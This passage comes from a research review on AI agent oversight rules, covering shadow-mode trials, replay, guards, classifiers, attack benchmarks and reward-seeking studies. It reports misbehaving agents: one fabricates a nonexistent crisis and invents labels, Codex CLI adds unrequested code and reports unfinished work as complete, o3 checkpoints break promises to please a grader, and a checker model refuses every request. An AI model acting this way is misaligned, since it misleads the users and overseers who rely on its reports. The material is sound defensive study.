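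To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to send almost every safe action to a person. Sending nearly everything also gave the lowest total penalty, but that follows largely from the penalties Turan chose. Sending a safe action to a person adds 1, and allowing an action that should be blocked adds 50. The set has only 42 safe actions, so reviewing all 125 actions gives a total of 42, which is less than the penalty for allowing one action that should be blocked.

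Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The majority vote matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but an owner who tunes a rule to one person's labels should expect some colleagues to find it too strict and others too lax.

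To study fatigue, Turan assumed that a reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of a correct decision is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer starts to slip after 25 reviews and reaches the floor of 20% after 65. Under this model, reviewing everything let more danger through than reviewing somewhat less:

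| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to send to review | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to review let the malicious action through 40% of the time after only 50 harmless ones. With a guard that sent 26%, it took about 100 harmless actions to reach the same rate.

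These results follow from the assumed formula, not from measurements of people. The 1,053 testers provide some evidence of decline, since their catch rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session. But they caught only 17% even when fresh, whereas Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. To set its own review rate, a team could plant harmless test prompts at different points in real sessions and use the measured catch rates instead of the assumed curve.

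### What replay can settle before a rule blocks

Before promoting a rule, a team can replay a fixed set of recorded calls to see how a fixed version of the rule decides them and whether another version would do better. Replay can also reveal that the rule lacks information it needs. Yang and colleagues tested all three by replaying their recorded calls.

The first thing to measure is how much the checker's verdicts vary between runs on the same actions. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, missing 13 in the live run and 10 and 16 in two replays. An owner who replayed two versions of a rule once each could therefore see a difference of six misses even if both versions worked equally well. Replaying each version several times would show how much of a difference is noise.

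A replay also has to include acceptable actions, because someone who counts only misses could promote a checker that doesn't work. When the researchers replaced the model in Claude Code's checker with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 acceptable actions from another benchmark.

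The largest improvement came from telling the checker what the user was allowed to change. The researchers added a sentence to each request, limiting it, for example, to one user's development files for one component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false positive rate from 42% to 2%. Miss rates for Codex and Qwen Code also fell sharply, to between 20% and 26%. These are best-case results because the added sentences came from the answer key, and a user's own description of the limits would probably leave something out.

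Once the limits were explicit, adding tool results also helped, cutting the miss rate from 9% to 2% across ten model settings in a common test procedure. For commands that cancelled a job by its identifier, the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because the identifier alone doesn't show who owns the job. Auto mode leaves tool results out to protect against planted instructions. Replay can measure how much this raises the miss rate, but it can measure how many attacks are stopped only if the recordings contain attacks.

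The researchers then ran the tasks again from the beginning with the added sentences. In 384 runs, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The 8% miss rate from the replay correctly measured how Claude Code's checker handled the old calls, but the agents were no longer making those calls.

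## Case reports of agent rules run in shadow mode

Replay covers only calls that agents have already made. A few teams have run a rule in shadow mode on a live system, then enforced it and published the results. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account, following one detector from offline tests through shadow mode to enforcement.

### An observer that reads finished output

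Wu runs a system of language-model agents that gathers material and sends a user digests and analyses. The system sometimes turns an internal error into believable text. In one case, it used captured error pages to write an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist. Wu had earlier studied 22 failures that raised no usable alarm, and found that people discovered about 70% of them by reading the output, while thousands of automated tests kept passing.

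The observer takes over part of that reading. At 6:30 each morning, it scans the finished output for five warning signs, such as error codes in the text or the same filler repeated three times. If it finds one, a language model reads the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation that isn't in the text.

In shadow mode, the observer's verdicts appear only in a separate part of a report. In enforcing mode, they also lower the system's quality scores and alert a person. The observer runs after the agents have finished and never blocks anything, so the study can't show how agents respond to a block.

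Wu first tested the five warning signs offline. The last column below applies the zero-event bound to each result.

| Test cases | Result | Still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 6 of 6 caught | a miss rate of up to 39% |
| Sound outputs | 0 of 4 flagged | a false positive rate of up to 53% |
| New kinds of failure | 0 of 4 caught | a catch rate of up to 53% |

The bounds assume random samples, but these cases weren't random. Wu designed the warning signs from past failures, so the first row shows only that the observer detects what it was built to detect. When Wu switched off the one sign that each detection depended on, the observer missed all six known failures, which confirms that those signs were needed. Even a perfect observer of this kind would miss 16 of Wu's 24 labelled incidents, such as a process that died silently, because they left no text for a user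 to read.

### Promotion criteria fixed in advance

The people deciding whether to promote the observer had also built it. To limit their bias, Wu borrowed pre-registration from experimental science, where researchers commit to their analysis before they see the data. Wu wrote three promotion criteria before reading the shadow data, and all three had to hold:

1. There is no unfixed false alarm that recurs daily or across several sources.
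2. The observer has made at least one confirmed catch, or the shadow period contains no alerts.
3. Days without alerts cost almost nothing in calls to the language model.

The first live run, on June 29, raised a false alarm. About ten sources used the same star-rating field, and the observer wrongly classified the repeated ratings as filler. The alarm would have recurred every day. The four sound outputs in the offline test hadn't exposed the problem. Wu fixed it the same day, and the official 26-day shadow period, from June 30 to July 25, passed without an alert. Wu checked the criteria on July 24 and changed the setting the next day.

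The criteria have a serious gap because they can keep a noisy observer from being promoted but don't test whether an observer catches anything. An observer that had lost its connection would raise no false alarms, have a period without alerts and cost nothing, so it would pass all three. A working observer with one isolated false alarm and no real catches would fail the second criterion.

Wu acknowledges that the observer's value was unproven when it was promoted. The argument for promoting it anyway was that a quiet detector adds no noise, that one setting reverses the change, and that waiting for a real failure could leave the observer in shadow mode indefinitely, as happens to some access-control rules. This argument is reasonable for a detector that only sends alerts, but weaker for a rule that blocks agents, because its first mistake could end a session. A fourth criterion could provide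 the missing evidence by requiring the observer to catch known failures planted in the live output during the shadow period.

Wu also set rules for analysing the enforcing period, including a commitment to publish a negative result. The paper's abstract says the rules were set before that period began, but the paper later dates them to July 31, five days after the first enforcing run. The rules still limited how Wu could interpret the data, but the observer had produced several daily reports by then.

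### What the quiet days can show

Wu planned 14 days of enforcement and observed 12. The analysis rules excluded the first day because its log entry lacked the field that identifies the mode, and the computer was off on the last day. The observer issued no verdicts during the 12 observed days.

With no alerts, precision is 0/0, so any value from 0% to 100% is consistent with the data. It would be unjustified to report 100% because there were no false alarms, or 0% because there were no correct alerts. The paper reports the precision as undefined, as Wu's rules required.

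The quiet days do limit how often the observer raises alerts. For the 26 shadow days, the zero-event bound on the daily alert rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 10.9%

The observer could therefore average about three false alerts a month and still have a 5% chance of raising none in 26 days. For the 12 enforcing days alone, the upper bound on the daily chance of an alert is 22%. Both figures assume that every day has the same independent chance of an alert. A postscript reports 56 later log entries in enforcing mode, also without a verdict. At one entry a day, they would lower the bound to about 5%, although Wu added a sixth warning sign during that time.

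These bounds don't limit the miss rate, because a quiet day can mean either that nothing went wrong or that the observer missed it. Some of the later quiet days were misses. On August 18, Wu read a nightly report and noticed two wrong source-reliability labels, one of which the system had invented. None of the five warning signs covered such labels, so Wu added a sixth that day. Later in August, Wu recorded another problem that a person had found first, a nightly report that took nearly all its citations from a single month. These misses are consistent with the offline test, in which the observer caught none of four new kinds of failure.

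In September, Wu found that the observer had been reading only the last entry of the day from any source that ran more than once a day. The fault predated the shadow period, so the observer had read only part of the output even on the 26 clean days.

### Faults in the switch itself

Before promoting the observer, Wu checked whether the mode setting reached the program. It didn't, because the script that launched the observer never loaded the file containing the setting. Shadow mode was the default, so changing the setting to "on" would have had no effect.

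Preparing for the switch exposed a second fault, this time in the log. For about two months, automated tests running on the production machine had added about three invented failures a day to the observer's score history. Anyone who counted those entries as real would have based the promotion decision on test data. Wu removed their source and wrote a rule to exclude any such entries from the analysis.

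A third fault appeared on the first day of enforcement. The software added the observer's verdicts to its list of problems only after building the scoring prompt. Reports described the verdicts as affecting the scores, but the scores were identical to those in shadow mode. A code audit found the fault within a day.

The same audit found that the observer could display its confidence backwards. If the language model rejected an alarm with 90% confidence, the report showed 90% confidence that the alarm was correct. An owner who set a threshold from those numbers would have moved it in the wrong direction.

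The results alone would not have revealed a broken switch, because the log would have been quiet whether the observer worked perfectly or never left shadow mode. Wu found the faults by inspecting the code. A planted failure would also test the switch. The observer should produce the same verdict on it in both modes, but lower the score and alert someone only in enforcing mode.

By the end of the study period, Wu had recorded ten faults in the observer, none of which were found through its ordinary operation. The case shows that such faults can go unnoticed in daily use, but not how common they are, because it covers one system, built and judged by one person with an AI assistant.

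### A gate that went on to block tool calls

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports a case closer to the branch-deletion rule. Its gate, Nous, checks agents' tool calls using fixed rules and a language model. Nous ran in shadow mode for at least 11 days while an older rule-based system stayed in force, and the two agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls.

Agreement that high is weak evidence of accuracy when most calls are harmless. If the older system had flagged 100 calls, a gate that allowed everything would have agreed with it 99.67% of the time. The disagreements are more useful. Nous flagged 161 calls that the older system had allowed. The paper counts 157 of these flags as correct, and the other four were wrong. If all 157 were correct, 97.5% of the additional flags were justified.

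That figure depends on a weak review. The paper's first author, who developed the gate, checked only a sample of the 157 and knew what Nous had decided. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. Most of the 157, and all four mistakes, involved an agent reading something and then sending it to someone, so the right answer depended on whether the recipient was authorised.

The comparison also can't reveal harmful calls that both systems allowed. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack an agent, Nous stopped only 4 of 27 attacks. Many of its fixed rules matched commands from another benchmark and didn't cover the email and payment tools in this one. A general-purpose language model with a simple prompt recognised 16 of the 27, but its task was easier because it received a description of the attacker's goal instead of the tool call.

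After the shadow period, Nous became the main system for intercepting calls. Zhang and Jiang report no regressions afterwards, but they don't say how long they observed it, how many calls it blocked or what agents did after being blocked. Readers therefore can't compare the shadow data with results under enforcement.

### Constitutional classifiers on production traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They target jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Although they don't check tool calls, their shadow test used far more realistic traffic than most tests of agent rules.

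In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version of the classifier system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A low-compute first check used the model's internal activity and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

This flag rate also sets an upper limit on the false positive rate. Even if every flag was wrong, the system would have flagged only about 0.05% of acceptable traffic. An owner can calculate this limit without labels, which makes it one of the most useful numbers to take from a shadow log. Precision is unknown because nobody reports how many of the flagged conversations were harmful.

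Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but their table supports a smaller improvement. It lists 0.073% for their version of the older design, and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs, both lower than the new system's rate. These systems guarded different models, so some of the differences may come from the traffic.

An average over all traffic can also hide a group of users for whom the classifier works badly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one general exam set but 26% from a much harder set. If one conversation in 1,000 were a question like those in the harder set, these errors would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall flag rate. An agent rule could likewise wrongly flag much of the work of a small team whose normal tasks include deleting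 databases, while barely changing the overall rate.

To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. The previous design had five in 569,000, or 0.009 per thousand. The apparent improvement could be chance, because with only one event the 95% interval for the new system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. Testing separately with ordinary traffic and with attackers was still sound, because ordinary traffic shows how often a classifier interferes with normal use, while determined attackers are better at finding what it misses.

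### Three staged rollouts compared

The papers on Uber's Persona Guardrail, PayPal's gateway for language-model traffic and VeriWeave Govern each describe a plan for moving from shadow mode to enforcement, but they give much less detail about the results.

| System | Planned stages | Measured | Described or recommended without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona Guardrail** | shadow mode, limited enforcement, full enforcement | error rates on a benchmark and in production | what the shadow runs found, and how often a rollout was stopped |
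| **PayPal's gateway** | shadow mode or a pilot, then enforcement | speed, reliability and use | how many wrong blocks shadow mode prevented |
| **VeriWeave Govern** | observation, shadow mode, selective enforcement, broad enforcement | error rates on synthetic and constructed cases | the entire rollout |

Uber uses shadow mode partly to find legitimate requests that the guardrail's description of permitted behaviour leaves out. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. They don't give the number of labelled cases or any rates from the shadow stage, so readers can't check how well shadow mode predicted these results.

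One study found evidence that revising a policy from its errors helps on new cases. The researchers divided their benchmark into three parts and tested each version of the policy on a part that hadn't been used to develop it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% after one revision and 96.7% after a second. The second revision also raised the false positive rate from 2.7% to 3.9%, so an owner who looked only at accuracy would have missed a drawback for users.

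*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* warns that a new spending limit on PayPal's gateway can block people immediately if its owner activates it while enforcement is on. The gateway checks each limit against stored usage records, including those from before the limit existed. If an administrator creates a $500 monthly limit on the 20th, someone who has already spent $620 that month will be blocked on their next request. The gateway can test a draft limit against current usage to show who is already over it, but this test doesn't predict who will reach it later.

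In PayPal's shadow mode, users can see how close they are to a limit. Some may cut their spending before enforcement begins, so the log can include part of their response to the limits.

If the gateway fails to evaluate a spending policy, it logs the failure in shadow mode but denies the request under enforcement. An owner who forecasts blocks from the policy's decisions, without counting these failures, will therefore underestimate the number of blocks.

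For VeriWeave Govern, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend enforcing clear-cut decisions first and extending enforcement only once the team understands the human reviewers' workload. They tested the software on 60,000 synthetic cases and 150 constructed ones, but report no live rollout. Two people labelled the 150 cases independently, without seeing the system's decisions, and agreed on every one. They judged 80 actions acceptable, and VeriWeave sent 30 of those (37.5%) to a person unnecessarily. The developers' draft labels had also marked 30 actions for review that the two labellers would have allowed, so a test against the draft labels would probably have hidden the unnecessary reviews.

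### A checklist for promotion and rollback

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording work shared by people and agents, lists evidence to collect before moving an agent out of shadow mode. The list includes agreement with human decisions, how often people override the agent, incidents, delays, costs, and whether results hold across teams and shifts. The specification sets no thresholds because they depend on the field. The owner of an oversight rule could use the same list, although agreement alone can mislead, as it did with Nous.

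The checklist below combines these recommendations with lessons from the cases. A step is marked "evidence" if a reported case shows a problem that the step found or that it addresses, "partial" if the evidence is indirect or has no comparison, and "recommended" if no reported result supports it yet.

| Step | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Before promotion** | | |
| Fix the criteria before reading the log | partial | Wu did this, but there is no comparison with a team that didn't |
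| Check that the mode setting reaches the program | evidence | this exposed Wu's dead switch |
| Keep test data out of the log, or mark it | evidence | Wu's tests had added false entries for two months |
| Plant known failures in both modes | partial | this could have exposed Wu's ineffective enforcing mode, but Wu found it another way |
| Test for misses separately from the live log | evidence | Nous stopped 4 of 27 attacks despite 99.47% agreement in shadow mode |
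| Use independent reviewers who can't see the rule's decisions | evidence | VeriWeave's reviewers disagreed with 30 of the developers' 150 labels |
| Break down false positives by type of work | evidence | the original constitutional classifiers flagged 26% of hard chemistry questions |
| Test usage limits against current totals | recommended | PayPal's gateway supports this |
| Count evaluation errors as possible blocks | partial | PayPal's gateway denies requests on such errors only under enforcement |
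| Set limits for overrides, incidents, delay and cost | recommended | CHAP lists the measures without thresholds |
| **During and after promotion** | | |
| Enforce on a small share of activity first | partial | Uber does this, and Cloudflare's outage shows the risk of a sudden global release |
| Record failures that people find first as misses | evidence | people found failures that Wu's observer had missed |
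| Keep a tested way back | recommended | Wu and Uber describe one, but neither reports using it |

The best way to roll back a rule depends on what it replaced. Wu can return the observer to shadow mode by changing one setting, but this would lose some alerts. Returning a blocking rule to shadow mode would remove its protection, so it is safer to restore the previous enforced version, if there is one, as Uber plans to do. In either case, the owner should test turning enforcement on and off, because a setting that fails to turn it on may also fail to turn it off.

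None of these cases gives a numerical trigger for rollback, but a rule's owner can derive one from the number of sessions with at least one block, which a shadow log predicts better than the total number of blocks. If the log predicts an average of five such sessions a day and they occur independently, there will be 11 or more on only about 1.4% of days, so a count that high would be a good reason to pause the rollout and read the new blocks. A low count is harder to interpret because the rule may have stopped working, so the owner should keep planting known failures after promotion.

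## Experiments that compare agents with and without blocking

Measuring how blocking affects an agent requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Two experiments from November 2026 tried this. One compared three versions of the same customer-service work, and the other lost its main comparison because of a script error.

### LeanGuard's three arms

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A rule might require the customer to confirm an exchange, or the agent to look up an order before changing it. When the researchers replayed the guarded runs, all 7,720 decisions matched the live ones. The rules themselves therefore add no random variation, unlike a classifier built on a language model.

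They tested the guard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks three times, once in each arm of the experiment. In the first arm, nothing checked the agent's tool calls. In the second, the guard blocked forbidden calls and told the agent only that the call had not run. In the third, the guard also told the agent which rule the call broke and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

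| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | none | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions stopped | none | 620 | 526 |
| Stopped actions that later ran properly | none | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Episodes with a violation, according to a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Replaying the unguarded runs showed that at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of the 1,390 episodes, ran and changed something. No forbidden call ran in the guarded arms, but this was guaranteed because the guard runs only calls its own rules allow. The judge's figures are a better test of whether agents did other harm after a block, because the judge worked from the benchmark's full written policy. Those figures also fell, so there is no sign that blocking pushed agents into other violations. However, the judge was one of the five models under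 test, and an audit found that it sometimes ignored facts the guard had checked.

Denying calls without an explanation reduced task success by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). With explanations, the loss was 1.8 points (p = 0.21). That result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about one, so it does not show that blocking with explanations left task success unchanged. The loss was concentrated in the retail tasks, where success stayed 7.9 points lower even with explanations, while airline and phone tasks gained about 2.5 points. Part of the retail loss may come from a rule that let agents modify each order only once. The rule flagged 158 calls, and reviewers reading a shadow log could have spotted that it was stricter than the shop's own policy.

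Explaining denials to the agent cut the number of blocked calls by 27% under the same rules. About half of that reduction came from fewer attempts at each forbidden action, which fell from 1.59 to 1.37 on average, and the rest came from fewer distinct forbidden actions. To forecast the number of blocks from a shadow log, an owner therefore also has to decide what the agent will read when a call is blocked.

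Single runs are noisy. The largest model solved 75.9% of tasks when denials came without explanations and 71.2% when they came with them. The outcome differed between the two arms on 73 tasks, but on 51 of those neither run had received a denial, so the explanations could not have caused the difference. The simulated customer or the agent had said something different early on.

Sankar and colleagues also ran two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, on the same tasks. Changes forbidden by LeanGuard's rules happened in 2.0% of episodes with no guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent. Neither guard's difference from the unguarded rate is statistically significant. Progent also lowered task success to 66.9%. A guard can therefore reduce task success without measurably reducing the violations its owner cares about, although ToolSafe and Progent were not enforcing LeanGuard's rules.

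### Comparing the replay with live blocking

The replay's count of 33 forbidden calls leaves out those that failed or changed nothing, while the bare-denial arm's count of 983 includes every call the guard stopped. The roughly thirtyfold difference therefore doesn't show how much blocking increases forbidden calls. The appendix gives enough detail for a fairer comparison.

The replay found at most 587 forbidden calls in the unguarded runs, across all kinds of rule failure. It could not check whether customers had given consent, and it left out the two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. The two guarded arms together stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 72 were software faults, 164 broke only the stricter rules, and 338 lacked the customer's confirmation, though some of those 338 broke other rules too. Excluding the first two groups leaves an average of 733 calls per arm, or 564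 if all the unconfirmed calls are also excluded. By that measure, the replay's total was between about right and a fifth too low.

The mix of failures differed much more. The table halves the guarded totals to give an average per arm, and a call that failed in two ways counts in both rows.

| Why the call broke the rules | No guard, by replay | Guarded, average per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Not a valid call for this agent | 312 | 276 |
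| Wrong for the current state | 36 | 79 |
| Earlier step missing | 187 | 124 |
| Record belongs to someone else | 13 | 134 |
| Policy rules the action out | 40 | 157 |

An owner who used the replay to decide which rules to refine would have started with missing steps and paid little attention to the last two rows, whose figures were far higher under enforcement. Retries can explain some of the increase but are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in the fourth row, so the replay and the live guard may have checked ownership differently. Even in the unguarded arm, none of the 312 invalid calls took effect, because the benchmark's own software rejected them.

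### A rule that allows only reading

The second LeanGuard test used DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attempts to make an agent act against its user. The agents had permission to read the customer's records but not to write anything. Attacks that directly gave the agent harmful instructions succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it. The success rate of attacks planted in material the agent read fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

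Most of that loss was predictable. Both arms started from the same state, and the agents always chose their most likely output, so the two runs of a task should have matched until the first stopped call. They did in 82.8% of pairs. In those pairs, excluding the medical tasks, 76.2% of ordinary runs contained a call that the guard would stop. That figure could have been measured from a shadow log before anyone lost any work. In the phone-company tasks, which rarely need to write anything, the success rate on ordinary runs stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

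In the medical tasks, blocking caused failures that a shadow log would have missed. The guard refused to register the patient in every ordinary case, and most later calls then failed because no such patient existed. The guard stopped 36,511 calls in those runs. Shadow mode would have flagged the registration once and let it through, so the resulting failures would not have happened. Refusing the registration was the guard's first intervention in 992 of the 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved without the guard but failed with it. In another 810, the guard first intervened to enforce the ban on writing.

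In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard had allowed no tool call that changed anything. What the agent told the user caused the harm, such as a false bill amount. A rule on tool calls cannot stop such statements in either mode.

### A rules file and a gate

Many teams put a page of written rules in a code repository and expect coding agents to follow it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, which is a filter that blocks listed requests regardless of what the agent has read. Agents worked with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Three of the agents also faced four temptations: a service that refused them, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a planted software package.

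The plan was to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate. Dhuri's script ran them only with the gate, except in the package test, which had no gate. It ran the neutral-file arm only without the gate. The experiment therefore cannot show how often the rules file would have kept agents from breaking a rule that nothing enforced.

Agents made a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 gated runs, three without the file and two with it. All five were runs of OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs. The gate probably doesn't explain why the share was higher in the ungated runs. In one of the 15 repositories, the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it, but no ungated run followed that instruction. In the other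 14, the gate did nothing until an agent made its first forbidden request. The different files, the order of the runs or chance could explain the difference.

Dhuri points out that the gated and ungated runs are no longer comparable after the first block. Four of the five gated runs made one forbidden request each, and the fifth made seven. A log showing eleven blocks would suggest a more widespread problem than the five runs that produced them.

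The experiment had 15 runs per arm at each boundary, below its registered minimum of 20 for giving any verdict. Even that minimum is small for events this rare. If the true rates matched the observed ones, three in 45 and two in 45, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,700 runs per arm. The other two agents made no attempt in 60 gated runs, so by the zero-event bound their true rate could still be almost 5%.

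The clearest result is on ordinary work, where Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. One rule in the file was to add a safeguard against repeated requests, and another was to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the safeguard even where the task didn't mention it, and failed hidden tests, which were based on the task. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the work complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests had passed. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, and Codex CLI passed every test with the neutral file.

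That drop comes from 12 small repositories, one run of each, and one version of the agent, so its size may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a rule can change an agent's work without blocking anything. If an owner describes a new rule in the agent's instructions at the start of a shadow trial, the description may change the runs the trial was supposed to record.

### How agents respond within a session

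After a denial, an agent can repeat the call, fix what was missing, ask the user, try something else or give up. On τ²-bench, agents repeated the same call and were denied again after 30% of denials without an explanation and 22% of denials with one. They satisfied the missing requirement and got the same call through after 4% of unexplained denials and 7% of explained ones. Agents solved the task in about three quarters of the episodes with such a recovery, compared with about 35% of those with a denial and no recovery. Recoveries may have been more common in easier tasks, which could explain the difference.

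What an agent can usefully do depends on why the rule objected. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by the remedy each one needed:

| Remedy | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of the agent's own tools | 534 |
| Take an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the values in the call | 252 |
| None, because the action had already happened | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
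| None, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

Only 153 of these, or 9%, were outright prohibitions. A shadow log records both a missing confirmation and a prohibited refund as denials, but under enforcement the missing confirmation may require only one question, while the prohibited refund should not go ahead at all. An owner who logs the reason for each denial can forecast the two separately. Agents also sometimes reach a blocked result another way, which a count of blocks does not show.

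When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic describes the limits of three denials in a row and 20 in a session as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

Scattered classifier mistakes are very unlikely to trigger the limit of three consecutive blocks. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, three independent wrong blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million acceptable calls. Reviewers should start with the sessions that reach the limit, because these almost certainly have one persistent problem, either an agent that keeps attempting a harmful action or a classifier that keeps blocking the same acceptable one.

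Limits like these also cut sessions short, which makes a shadow log harder to interpret. A session with 30 flagged deletions in a row adds 30 flags to the log, but with blocking on, it could produce at most three blocks before the user stepped in. The owner can roughly estimate the number of interruptions by counting the logged sessions that contain three consecutive flags or 20 in total. This estimate is probably too high, since many agents would change course after the first denial. Anthropic does not report how often sessions reach either limit.

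### How users respond

People adapt to oversight by changing its settings. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, because they let a general-purpose programming language run. The share of users with such allow rules grew by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had bypassed permissions or told the system not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

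These users were responding to prompts, which they approved 97% of the time, not to blocks. They may react differently to a classifier that interrupts them less often but blocks actions outright. There was also no comparison group to show why users acted as they did. Still, the figures suggest that many people will loosen a control that interrupts them often.

Such changes can remove activity from an oversight log. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on because they would let commands skip the classifier, but narrower rules still apply. For its strictest category, which covers sending code or secrets outside, a user who wants the action to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The log then ends with a correct block and doesn't show what happened next.

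A rule can also seem to improve because the people it bothers most have stopped using it. Suppose 20 users each get ten wrong blocks a week and 80 users get one each, for a total of 280. If half of the first group switch the rule off, the total falls by 36%, to 180, even though the rule has not changed. To catch this, the rule's owner needs to track how many users and calls the rule still covers, as well as what it decides.

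### How training might change later agents

Models also adapt more slowly, from one version to the next. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do the intended task, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their work bears on oversight rules because their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model in use.

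The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

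The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At an earlier stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late model's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

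The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This may be one reason results differ between training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

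Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues test an oversight rule tuned from logs. Their findings would be relevant if a developer used a rule's decisions in training, for example by scoring denied actions as failures. The next model might then trigger fewer flags because it had stopped doing harmful things, or because it had learned which harmful things the rule flags. These two cases would produce the same flag counts but different miss rates, so a developer who trains on a rule's decisions should keep labelling a random sample of unflagged actions and hold back some seeded tests from training.

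### The missing comparison

No experiment described here takes a rule that someone tuned on a shadow log and measures whether it performs under enforcement as the log predicted. LeanGuard comes closest, but its authors wrote their rules from the benchmark's policy and did not tune them on logs. The missing experiment would give the same agent the same tasks and randomly assign each run to shadow mode or enforcement. It could go like this:

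1. Run the agent on one set of tasks with the original rule in shadow mode, and let the rule's owner tune the rule on the log.
2. Freeze the agent and both versions of the rule.
3. Take new tasks, and assign runs of each task at random to shadow mode, to the original rule enforced, or to the tuned rule enforced.
4. Replay both versions over the new shadow runs, and publish the forecasts before anyone reads the enforced runs.
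5. Have reviewers who don't know the arm judge the final result of each run, including any harm by a route the rule did not flag.

Both versions can share one shadow arm, because neither affects a run while it only logs. All runs would use disposable copies of the environment, so harmful actions in the shadow arm would not affect real systems.

| Measure | Forecast from the shadow arm | Likely reason for a gap |
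|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one flag | same share | chance, or a fault in the set-up |
| Blocks per run | flags per run | retries, or steps that agents never reach |
| Runs that end in harm | only those with an unflagged harmful action | workarounds, or harm that follows from a block |
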